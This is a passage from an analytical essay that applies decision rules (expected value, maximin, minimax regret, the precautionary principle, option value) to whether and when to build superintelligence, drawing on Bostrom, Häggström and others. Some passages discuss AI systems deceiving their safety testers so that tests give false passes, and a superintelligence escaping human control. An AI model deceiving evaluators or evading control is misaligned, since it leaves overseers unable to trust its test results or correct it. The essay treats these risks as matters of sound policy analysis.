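Delay does harm mainly in state A, where people could safely have had the benefits sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. A superintelligence wouldn't save them all, but someone who expects it to cure most diseases might think 10 points is far too little to deduct for a long delay. If the deduction were 50 points instead, research first would average −85 in state C and would beat never building only when the chance of C was below 37%. Building now would beat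 research first if the chance of A was above 90% and the only other possible state was B.

Safety tests can themselves create false confidence. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that no finite set of tests can cover all the situations an AI will meet once millions of people are using it. He also argues that safety testing is largely circular, because testers can trust the results only if the AI is unable or unwilling to deceive them, and whether it would is one of the things they need to find out. He concludes that such tests are, strictly speaking, useless. That goes too far, because tests still catch systems that hide their bad behavior poorly. But the circularity is a good reason to expect more false passes as AI becomes more capable.

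False confidence can also come from treating an inconclusive result as a pass. Häggström recalls that before the first atomic explosion in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. A report by three of them found this very unlikely but called further work highly desirable. The project had gone ahead with the explosion anyway. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that more research was needed, and released the model. Neither decision ended in disaster, but in both cases the people in charge acted without a conclusive answer. Bostrom observes that testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on what they learn.

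### Could safety work make failure worse?

The table is based on the assumption that research can, at worst, waste time or produce a false pass. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures could be harmful even when they work as intended.

One argument about AI uses the analogy of a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her get higher before she falls. If she falls now she may break a few bones, but a fall from higher up will kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

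1. A safety failure will certainly happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will probably be more powerful when it comes.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to the hard-to-believe conclusion that we shouldn't make AI safer. They challenge readers to choose a premise to reject. They don't apply the argument to ordinary precautions such as sterilising a scalpel, which doesn't make the scalpel more dangerous later.

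Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubt. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety requires precision that doing damage does not. And if people use a powerful AI to protect themselves against AI, even a short period when the danger outgrows the protection could be disastrous.

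These are good reasons to think that safety may fail, but the argument works only if failure is certain. Being certain of failure means being certain of state C in the decision table, where never building scores 0 and researching first scores −49. A person who gives state C a 50% chance doesn't have this reason to give up on safety, because the research might succeed.

Another reply is that the second premise is false because people could limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that damage is usually harder to undo than to prevent, and that nobody can bring back the dead. They concede that some measures both prevent failures and soften them, like handles on the cliff that the climber can grab as she falls.

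The most important reply is that later failures matter as well as the first. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we obviously should, even though the first attack to succeed would then be on the much larger town, because the town and the city will be destroyed either way. They answer that AI is different, since a small early disaster might make a large later one less likely.

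The comparison depends mainly on whether an early failure would lead people to stop building. Suppose that people lose 20 points from an early failure, lose 400 from a late one, and gain 100 if they succeed. Without safety work, the early failure happens, and the late one follows unless people stop building. With safety work, people either succeed or suffer only the late failure. The table gives the chance of success that safety work would need to be worth doing.

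| Chance that an early failure makes people stop | Safety work is better if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 76% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 10% | 4% |

The argument is therefore strong only if an early disaster would probably make people stop. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI improved its defences and kept building. Those incidents were far smaller than the failures Cappelen and colleagues have in mind, so people might react differently to 10,000 deaths. But letting a disaster happen in the hope that it will change people's minds is cruel and unreliable.

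The argument does identify a real danger in one kind of safety work, which makes AI dependable enough for companies to sell more of it and build bigger models. Cappelen and colleagues note that if AI seems safe, it will attract more money and develop faster. Other safety work investigates whether control would fail before anyone builds advanced AI. This research can only help, provided that people are prepared to act on the answer. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on certain kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their argument, and such bans would keep advanced AI from being built.

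### Where the numbers come from

Every result so far depends on the choice of −400. Counting years of life, as Bostrom does, would replace this figure with something measurable. He argues that superintelligence should be compared to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, not to Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die anyway without some great medical advance.

His simplest model has two choices, to launch a superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, people alive today have an average of about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

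(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the limit would fall to 33%.

In Bostrom's main case, success adds 1,360 years and death takes away 40. On the decision table's scale, where the gain is worth 100 points, that loss is worth about −3 instead of −400. A person with 40 years left would choose −400 if they expected success to add only ten years. The last two rows below apply assumptions from Bostrom's more elaborate models to his simplest one.

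| What success brings | Value of dying, if success is worth 100 | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life | −3 | 97% |
| 60 years | −200 | 33% |
| 60 years, each twice as good as a year now | −50 | 67% |
| 50 years | −400 | 20% |
| 1,400 years, with each extra year worth a little less than the one before | −8 | 93% |
| 1,400 years, with future years discounted by 3% annually | −126 | 44% |

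Discounting means counting a year of life for less the further off it is. At 3% a year, the centuries a superintelligence might add count for very little, which alone lowers the limit from 97% to 44%. The 97% is therefore less robust than it looks. Bostrom says he chose the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point.

Bostrom's *x* is the chance that everyone dies, whereas the −400 in the decision table is the value given to losing control. He adds that people might accept an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence, because it wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. He doesn't recommend launching at once. His later models allow for delay, and many favour a short pause once the technology is ready.

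The conversion also works backwards, from the risk someone would accept to how bad they must think extinction is. Häggström describes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%, which makes extinction worth −4,900 on the table's scale. Häggström says only that his own figure is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in the double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks add up. At 2% each, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

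### Future generations and diminishing returns

Bostrom's model counts only people alive now, which is surprising given his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He summarises that paper as showing that if future people count too, even very long delays in technology that make extinction less likely can theoretically be worthwhile.

There could be so many people in the future that they outweigh everything else. In Häggström's example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. A later paper by Bostrom conservatively estimated that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on Earth in the future, and counting them raises the average to 10 billion. Häggström is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, and he now considers future generations an impractical detour in arguments about AI. He thinks that if AI might kill everyone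 by 2030, people have enough reason to act without considering their distant descendants.

The strongest case for research first comes from counting future people. A ten-year delay loses very little compared with millions of years of future life, so research first would be worth nearly 100 in states A and B instead of 90. Counting future people supports never building less strongly, because a controlled superintelligence might protect them from pandemics and wars. If it did, giving it up for ever would put them at risk too.

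In his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones considered how much risk people should take for the sake of wealth. He describes a planner who can use AI to speed up economic growth, but each year of use carries the same risk of extinction. Bostrom reports that the best length of time to run the AI depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer, and that people should accept much more total risk if AI also lowers death rates.

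Suppose, to use invented figures, that a person's life at today's income is worth 40 and that no amount of money could make it worth more than 44. They should refuse any risk of death above 1 − 40/44, or about 9%, even if AI would make them infinitely rich. A second television adds less to a life than the first, but an extra year of healthy life may be nearly as good as the one before it. Someone who expects AI to cure ageing therefore has reason to accept more risk than someone who expects it only to raise incomes.

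### Objections to counting years of life

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Häggström makes a similar complaint in *Full speed ahead!*. He thinks that an average person, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would treat the question as mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

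Bostrom agrees that such wishes matter. He argues that concern for family roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. That is reasonable for people alive now, but it doesn't work for future generations, because concern for them is a reason for caution and no opposing concern cancels it. Bostrom accepts that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he hasn't done.

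Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. He is confident that they would call it a catastrophe, although nothing would be wrong under Bostrom's model, which counts only living people. He added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on people alive today than on problems such as nuclear waste, so such a model describes their behaviour better than one that counts all possible people equally. He doesn't claim that counting only the living is correct, but thinks it may deserve some weight among other moral views.

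Bostrom is probably right about how governments behave, but giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none. Another commenter calculated the difference using Bostrom's model of when to launch. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, a person who cares only about their own lifespan should wait about eight months. A person who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations should wait 11 years, and would still expect to live about 1,000 years. The longer wait would reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

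The same commenter noticed that Bostrom lets his probability of doom also stand for the share of the population that dies. The arithmetic therefore gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for a plan that certainly kills 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would approve of that plan. Bostrom replied that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that his simplest model ignores how benefits and deaths are distributed. He also said the model shows only that launching raises average life expectancy up to a 97% risk, not that such a risk is acceptable, although he headed his table of limits "Acceptable AI-risk".

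#### Who agreed to the operation?

Nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers. Häggström doesn't think every person on Earth should have a veto, because that would amount to a ban. In *Full speed ahead!* he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent at all. When Kulveit made a similar point, Bostrom answered that it can be useful to work out the risks and benefits of an operation without deciding who gets to choose.

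An average can hide large conflicts of interest between the people it covers. Suppose that a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life and a failed one would kill everyone. For someone with five years left, launching raises life expectancy if the risk of failure is below 80%. For someone with 60 years left, the limit is 25%. At a risk of 50%, the first person gains from the launch and the second loses, but the same decision applies to both. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that the old and the sick may deserve extra weight because they are worse off, which would favour an earlier launch, though the young might reply that they have more to lose.

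#### Fates worse than death

Bostrom's formula gives every year of life after a successful launch a positive value. A commenter called cousin_it objected that some futures could be worse than extinction. If a few powerful people made a superintelligence obey only them, they could keep everyone else in servitude forever. Another commenter replied that such rulers would have no economic use for servants once machines did everything better. But they could still keep servants out of cruelty or a wish to dominate.

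Suppose that a year of servitude would be as bad as a year of freedom would be good, and that either would last 1,400 years. Launching would then be worthwhile only if freedom were at least about 3 percentage points more likely than servitude, even if nobody thought extinction was likely.

This objection also affects the decision table. cousin_it's scenario has a value of 100 there because the AI does exactly what its owners want, which means control has worked. If 10% of controlled superintelligences served a tyranny as bad as losing control, the average value of controlled superintelligence would be 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−400) = 50. At 20%, the average would be 0, and building would be no better than never building even if control were certain to work.

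## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are disputed

People who think the probabilities of states A, B and C are guesswork still have to choose an option from the decision table. Some decision rules need a probability for every state, some need only a range of probabilities, and some need none.

Whatever the rule, it makes sense to start by removing clearly inferior options. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) recommend dropping any option that is never better than some other option and is worse than it in at least one state. For example, "research first, then build whatever the research finds" would score the same as "research first" in states A and B, but −400 instead of −49 in state C. All three options in the table remain after this step, since each is best in one state. Dominitz and Manski think there is no single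 best rule for choosing among the remaining options, only reasonable ones.

| | A: control works now | B: only after more research | C: never works | Expected value at 40%, 30%, 30% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | 100 | −400 | −400 | −200 | −400 |
| **Research first** | 90 | 90 | −49 | 48 | −49 |
| **Never build** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Expected value

This rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. If the chances of A, B and C are 40%, 30% and 30%, that option is to do research first.

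The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that policymakers shouldn't weight outcomes by their estimated probability when choosing AI policies. Insurers can estimate probabilities from past accidents, and poker players can calculate them from the rules of the game, but estimates of AI risk are only personal judgements. The essay adds that the consequences of each policy are just as uncertain.

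These are good reasons to distrust any single figure. But people who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. Anyone who accepts the table's values and prefers never building to research first is acting as if the probability of state C were above 65%. A decision-maker often needs to know only whether the probability is above or below a break-even point. If a regulator's range for state C is 20% to 50%, research first beats never building throughout the range, so the regulator doesn't have to pick a number. If the range is 40% to 91%, expected value doesn't settle the choice until somebody narrows the range or picks a figure inside it.

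### Maximin

Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. It needs no probabilities, and in this table it selects never building, whose worst case is 0.

The usual objection to maximin is that it considers only the worst case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option that yields 7 in the good state and 6 in the bad state with one that yields 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the bad state has only a 1% chance. It would likewise select never building even if the chance of state C were one in a billion. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, finds that maximin is often too conservative.

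Defenders of maximin reply that they don't recommend it for cases like these. They would use it only when people can't estimate the chances and the worst case is intolerable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner spells out these conditions in his version of the precautionary principle.

### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed judging each option by its regret, which is how much worse its outcome is than the best that any option could have achieved in the true state of the world. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

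| | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | 0 | 490 | 400 | 490 |
| **Research first** | 10 | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| **Never build** | 100 | 90 | 0 | 100 |

Research first has the smallest figure in the last column. Unlike maximin, this rule counts forgone benefits as a loss, so never building scores 100 instead of 0. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses the rule to rank climate policies when there is no strong consensus on which model is right. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies it to AI. It considers 13 possibilities for how well safety research works and how dangerous AI is, and looks for the commitment to safety research with the smallest worst regret, measured in percentage points of catastrophe probability.

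The result depends on how well the research detects danger. If *f* is the share of uncontrollable systems that pass, the regret of research first in state C is 10 + 390*f*. When *f* is above about 23%, this regret exceeds 100 and the rule selects never building.

A well-known objection is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice between the others. Suppose a government could also dismantle the factories that make advanced AI chips, and that this is worth 60 in state C, because it stops anyone else from building a superintelligence, and −20 in the other two states. The regret of research first in state C then rises from 49 to 109. The largest regret is 120 for dismantling the factories and still 100 for never building, so never building wins, although its payoffs and those of research first have not changed.

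Defenders of Savage's rule can answer that regret compares what people did with what they could have done, so it should change when they had more options. That seems reasonable if the options are real. But a lobbyist could also change the result by inventing an option, so a regulator using the rule should first check that somebody could carry out each option on the list.

### Optimism and ranges of probability

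The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between hoping for the best and fearing the worst. The decision-maker states a degree of optimism *α*, between 0 and 1, and scores each option as

*α* × (best outcome) + (1 − *α*) × (worst outcome).

With *α* at 50%, building now scores −150, researching first scores 20.5, and never building scores 0. Researching first scores highest when *α* is between about 35% and 97%. Never building scores highest below that range, and building now scores highest above it.

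One objection is that optimism is a matter of temperament, and the head of a laboratory may be more optimistic than the people who would share the risk. The rule at least requires developers to state how optimistic they are, so a company that wanted to build now would have to publicly defend an optimism of more than 97%.

Maxmin expected utility, a rule from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, is for people who have a range of probabilities but no single figure. Someone using the rule finds each option's lowest expected value within the range, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. If the chance of state C is between 40% and 91%, research first could have an expected value as low as −36, so the rule favors never building. It would favor research first if new evidence brought the top of the range below 65%. With a range of 0% to 100% for every state, the rule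 is the same as maximin.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* identifies ambiguity aversion as the principle behind such rules. It holds that people who can't give sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. But the favourable end of the range then has no influence on the decision. If somebody puts the chance of state C at 0% to 70%, Research first could be worth anything from −7 to 90, and the rule still selects never building. Such caution is easier to defend when a government is risking other people's lives than when a person risks only their own. However, anybody can make the rule select never building by widening the range, so both ends need evidence.

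### How the table is drawn

The −49 in state C is the weighted average of two results, −10 if the research reveals the danger and −400 after a false pass. Someone who doesn't trust the 10% false-pass rate has little reason to average them, and could instead split state C into two states, one for each result.

| | A | B | C, and the research reveals it | C, and the research gives a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
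| **Build now** | 100 | −400 | −400 | −400 |
| **Research first** | 90 | 90 | −10 | −400 |
| **Never build** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nothing about the world has changed, but the largest regret of research first is now 400, and minimax regret selects never building.

| Rule | Choice with C as one state | Choice with C split |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 40%, 30%, 30% | Research first | Research first |
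| Maximin | Never build | Never build |
| Minimax regret | Research first | Never build |
| Hurwicz, with 50% optimism | Research first | Never build |
| Maxmin expected utility, with C at 40% to 91% | Never build | Never build |

Hurwicz's rule does especially badly with the split table. Building now and researching first have the same worst outcome, but building now has a slightly better best outcome, so it scores higher at any degree of optimism above zero. The rule ignores the two middle columns, where researching first is hundreds of points better.

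The statistician Abraham Wald's method helps to decide which table is right. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that Wald judged a procedure such as "test the system and build it if it passes" by its average result within each state. That justifies the single column, provided people know how often the test is wrong. If they don't, each error rate they can't rule out becomes a separate state. If the false-pass rate could be 80%, research first has a regret of 322, and never building becomes the best choice under minimax regret. Under that rule, the choice of table therefore depends on whether the laboratory can show that its false-pass rate is below 23%.

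Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, suggest giving each state a degree of membership from 0 to 1, rather than simply including or excluding it, and multiplying its regret by that number. The numbers aren't probabilities and needn't add up to 1. If the false-pass state has a membership of 0.2 and the others have 1, the largest regret of the research-first option falls from 400 to 80, and that option wins again. It would lose if the false-pass state's membership were above 0.25. People who can't agree on a probability may not agree on a membership either, and Dominitz and Manski say it is an open question whether decision-makers will find the idea useful.

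They also allow for a state that nobody has thought of. Suppose the listed states have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which puts research first 48 points ahead of never building. Suppose also that in the unforeseen state, research first could be anywhere from 0 to 400 points worse than never building. Research first stays ahead if the unforeseen state has a weight below about 0.12. Above that, neither option is definitely better.

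### The precautionary principle

The usual summary of the precautionary principle is "better safe than sorry". The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applied to AI, this version rules out waiting for proof of danger, but it doesn't specify which measures to take.

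Philosophers disagree about which decision rule is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sven Ove Hansson's case of a dying lake. A chemical might save the lake, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and it would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death is worth −12 and the harm to animals −5, minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because the largest possible regret is 5 with the chemical and 7 without it. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because the worst outcome is −12 without the chemical and −17 with it. Hansson considers maximin the precautionary choice. Other writers prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

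Gardiner defends maximin only where four conditions hold, and most of them seem to hold for superintelligence.

1. Nobody can know the likelihoods, or any estimate is extremely insecure. The published estimates for AI range from well under 1% to 99%.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. This is the condition in dispute.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes. Losing control for good is one.
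4. The threat is realistic. According to Hopster, scholars of the principle all seem to agree that a far-fetched fantasy doesn't justify precaution. Nobody has seen a superintelligence escape control, but AI agents have already broken into other people's computers, and many specialists take the danger seriously.

Some philosophers hold that certain outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. People can test whether they believe this by asking whether they would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of losing control of AI in exchange for a cure for every disease. Most would probably accept, which means they care about the gains. They therefore don't meet the second condition, and Gardiner's argument doesn't commit them to maximin. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring only faster economic growth is much closer to meeting it. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether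 any one rule captures what people mean by caution, and offers a few precautionary practices from navigation instead.

The philosopher Daniel Steel's version of the precautionary principle is more flexible and gives regulators more guidance. He first sets a safety target, then requires the precaution to be proportional. This means that the same principle must not also forbid the precaution, and that regulators should choose the least costly of the precautions that pass this consistency test.

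Suppose the target is a chance of losing control of at most 5%. If the three states have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, building now has a 60% chance of losing control. Research first has a 3% chance (0.3 × 0.1) and never building has none. Both meet the target, but research first is more efficient because it gives up less. A regulator could apply the target without estimating the chance of state C, because if no more than 5% of uncontrollable systems pass the test, the chance of losing control can't exceed 5%, however likely state C is.

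#### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing. If it forbids every action that might endanger health or safety, it forbids both regulating and not regulating, since either could lead to deaths. AI seems a good example, because building a superintelligence might kill everyone and not building one might leave people to die of diseases it would have cured.

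According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein's argument works only if every risk, however small, triggers the precautionary principle, and if the dangers of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers on the two sides are often unequal. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares the two errors countries could make about a proposed treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. Wrongly refusing to sign leads to human extinction, while countries that wrongly sign risk forgoing economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and falling behind countries that ignore the treaty.

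It is harder to say whether forgoing AI would itself be a disaster. The 62 million deaths a year that Bostrom cites are disastrous and irreversible, but they already happen, and research without superintelligence can still reduce them. A later generation could also reverse a decision never to build it, but could not undo a permanent loss of control. Forgoing AI would therefore be a very large loss, but of a different kind from losing control of it, so the paralysis argument fails.

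That would change if a world without superintelligence were heading for a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, that only a superintelligence could stop. If that catastrophe were also worth −400, all three options in the split table would have the same worst case, and maximin would rank them equally. Anyone who argues this needs evidence that the catastrophe is realistic and that safer defences wouldn't work, just as the other side needs evidence that losing control is realistic.

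Steel also examines whether governments have more often erred by acting too late or by being too cautious. He found many cases, such as asbestos, in which they delayed and people suffered serious harm. In the supposed examples of excessive caution, governments had often imposed no regulation at all, or something as mild as a warning label on products containing saccharin. This is good evidence against requiring proof of harm before regulating, but weaker evidence for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would have far greater downsides than a warning label.

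### Should small chances of huge losses decide?

Critics of both precaution and expected value object that a big enough imaginary loss can outweigh anything. If extinction is assigned a value of minus a trillion, a one-in-a-billion chance of it is an expected loss of 1,000, which outweighs a guaranteed gain of 100. Anyone who can tell a frightening enough story can then dictate policy. *AI as Normal Technology* notes that cost-benefit analysis with infinite values tends to produce absurd conclusions.

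The objection is good when the probability is tiny, but most current estimates for AI aren't tiny. The table shows how large the loss must be for never building to be better than building now, if success is worth 100.

| Chance of losing control after building now | Loss at which never building is better |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 100 |
| 10% | More than 900 |
| 5% | More than 1,900 |
| 0.01% | More than about 1 million |
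| One in a billion | More than about 100 billion |

The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was a 5% chance of extinction or something close to it, and several researchers at AI companies have since said 10% or more. The chance of losing control may be higher. Even if it is only 5%, a person who thinks losing control is more than 19 times as bad as success is good has reason not to build now. That ratio isn't astronomical, and people routinely insure their homes against fires that are much less likely than 5%.

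The objection does apply to someone who puts the risk at about 0.01%, as the most sceptical scenarios do, and still opposes building advanced AI because quadrillions of people might live in the future. It also applies to anyone who treats a mere possibility as decisive. If the 5% has no solid basis, as a critic might argue, the true figure could be far lower, but it could also be higher. That is a reason to widen the range, not to lower the estimate.

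### Robust decision-making

The rules so far choose from a fixed list of options. Robust decision-making (Lempert 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*) uses computers to stress-test strategies against a very large number of plausible futures, in order to find where each strategy fails and improve it. Nobody has to agree on a forecast first. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that policies based on a contested forecast tend to end in gridlock, because people can't agree on the assumptions, or in overconfidence, because the plan fails if the forecast is wrong.

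In the split table, the research-first option does acceptably in every case except a false pass, so an analyst would look for ways to make false passes rarer or less damaging. This is the main advantage over maximin, which would reject the option because of that one case.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) discusses the worry that the method relies on probabilities after all. Somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to test, and a strategy that works in 90 of 100 futures sounds good partly because readers assume the futures are about equally likely. *Tough enough?* also quotes Lempert and his colleagues as saying that the method reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider, but doesn't determine the best strategy. That is less than a decision rule provides, but it may help people who disagree about the risk find measures they can all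 support.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) offers two tests for choosing preparedness measures: whether they are valuable across many possible futures, and whether they give cheap protection against the worst ones.

#### Resilience as a candidate

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose making society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want aligning AI to be only one part of a broad portfolio. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so they don't want to rely on keeping such models safe or scarce. They also expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which would leave time to prepare.

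Many resilience measures would help in states A, B and C alike. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, lists early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and help for software developers in using AI to defend their systems. It calls these "no regret" policies. But it also says that other resilience measures, such as releasing open models and having several competing regulators, might make a superintelligence harder to control. Those measures fail the test of doing acceptably in every state, although the essay still recommends pursuing them cautiously for now.

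Resilience also has to work against the danger in question. Suppose a resilience programme subtracts 5 points in every state and halves the loss after a false pass, from 400 to 200. Adding it to the research-first option lowers the result in states A and B from 90 to 85 and raises the result in state C from −49 to −34, which is worthwhile if the chance of state C is above 25%. If the programme reduced the loss by only a tenth, the result in state C would be −50, and the research-first option would be better without it in every state. The smaller reduction may be more realistic in the worst case, because a superintelligence that people can no longer stop might defeat most of their preparations. Resilience is more likely to help earlier, by keeping a small failure from growing into a permanent loss of control.

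Mengesha accepts that prevention comes first for risks of extinction, but argues that even 99% reliable prevention is unlikely to contain every failure. He thinks companies spend too little on resilience because they would bear the costs while everyone shared the benefits. Governments therefore have good reason to fund the no-regret measures now, but funding them doesn't settle whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

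### Matching the rule to the case

Which rule is appropriate depends mostly on what people know and on what they would give up.

- Expected value is best when the probabilities come from a track record, or when the whole plausible range is on one side of the break-even point. A company deciding whether to release a slightly improved version of a familiar model may be in this position.
- Maxmin expected utility suits a decision-maker who has evidence for both ends of a range and is taking risks on behalf of people who haven't agreed to them.
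- Minimax regret suits cases where nobody can defend a range, both mistakes are costly, and people can put rough numbers on the outcomes. It also needs a realistic list of options and a false-pass rate that somebody has measured.
- Maximin is reasonable when the safe option is tolerable, the extra gains matter little and the worst case is both realistic and permanent.
- Robust decision-making is most useful early on, while people can still change the options.

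Hurwicz's rule is hard to recommend for a decision this important because it ignores everything between the best and worst outcomes of each option. But asking people for their degree of optimism can be a good way to make that optimism explicit.

With these figures, maximin and minimax regret never select building now, and expected value selects it only if today's methods are almost certain to work, so a decision-maker can reject it without first choosing a rule. The rules give different answers on whether to do research first or never build. For that choice, it is best to commit to a rule before the estimates come in, because anyone who picks one afterwards can usually find one that supports what they already wanted to do.

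## Deciding whether to wait, and for how long

The decision table subtracts 10 points for researching first, whether the research takes six months or thirty years. A government that prefers research to building now still has to choose how long to wait. The best length depends on how fast research makes AI safer and how dangerous it is to wait.

### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher considered wilderness that people could develop now or later but could never restore. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, waiting has an extra benefit, because they can still act on what they learn. Economists call this benefit option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from a related idea. The OECD gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a chance to learn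 more before taking that step.

Suppose someone gives state A (control works now) an 85% chance and state C (control never works) a 15% chance. Building now is worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25, which is better than never building. Suppose also that a delay would lose 10 points but reveal for certain which state is true. Waiting is worth 0.85 × 90 − 0.15 × 10 = 75. If people learned nothing during the delay and built anyway, waiting would be worth only 16.5. The difference of 58.5 points is the option value.

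Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that waiting can be a mistake even though option value is never negative. If state A had a 99% chance, building now would be worth 95 and waiting 89. Arrow and Fisher claimed only that people should count the loss of flexibility against an irreversible action, not that they should never take one.

Waiting is also worth less if the research is unreliable. With an 80% false-pass rate, the value of waiting in the example falls from 75 to 28, barely more than building now. Irving's doubt that the answers will come in time amounts to doubting that waiting has much option value.

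The argument changes if people can learn only by building. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. That strengthens the case for some development and raises the question of how much is needed to get the information. By contrast, biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without clearing the forest.

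AI research resembles both cases. Anthropic learned that its safety training was inadequate for agents after building agents, but researchers can also learn by studying models that already exist. Weaker models are useful exploratory wells, but only a superintelligence can fully show whether a superintelligence would let people stop it, and by then the decision is irreversible.

### Danger from time and danger from progress

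Waiting carries its own risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in the world, so it adds risk every month. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far AI advances, not how long that takes.

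As an invented example, suppose ten advances separate today's AI from a superintelligence, each advance adds 1% to the total hazard, and each month of running the current models adds 0.2%. The total is 10 × 1% + 10 × 0.2% = 12% at one advance a month, and 10 × 1% + 30 × 0.2% = 16% at one every three months. Going slower therefore increases the hazard unless people use the extra 20 months to cut that 16% by more than a quarter.

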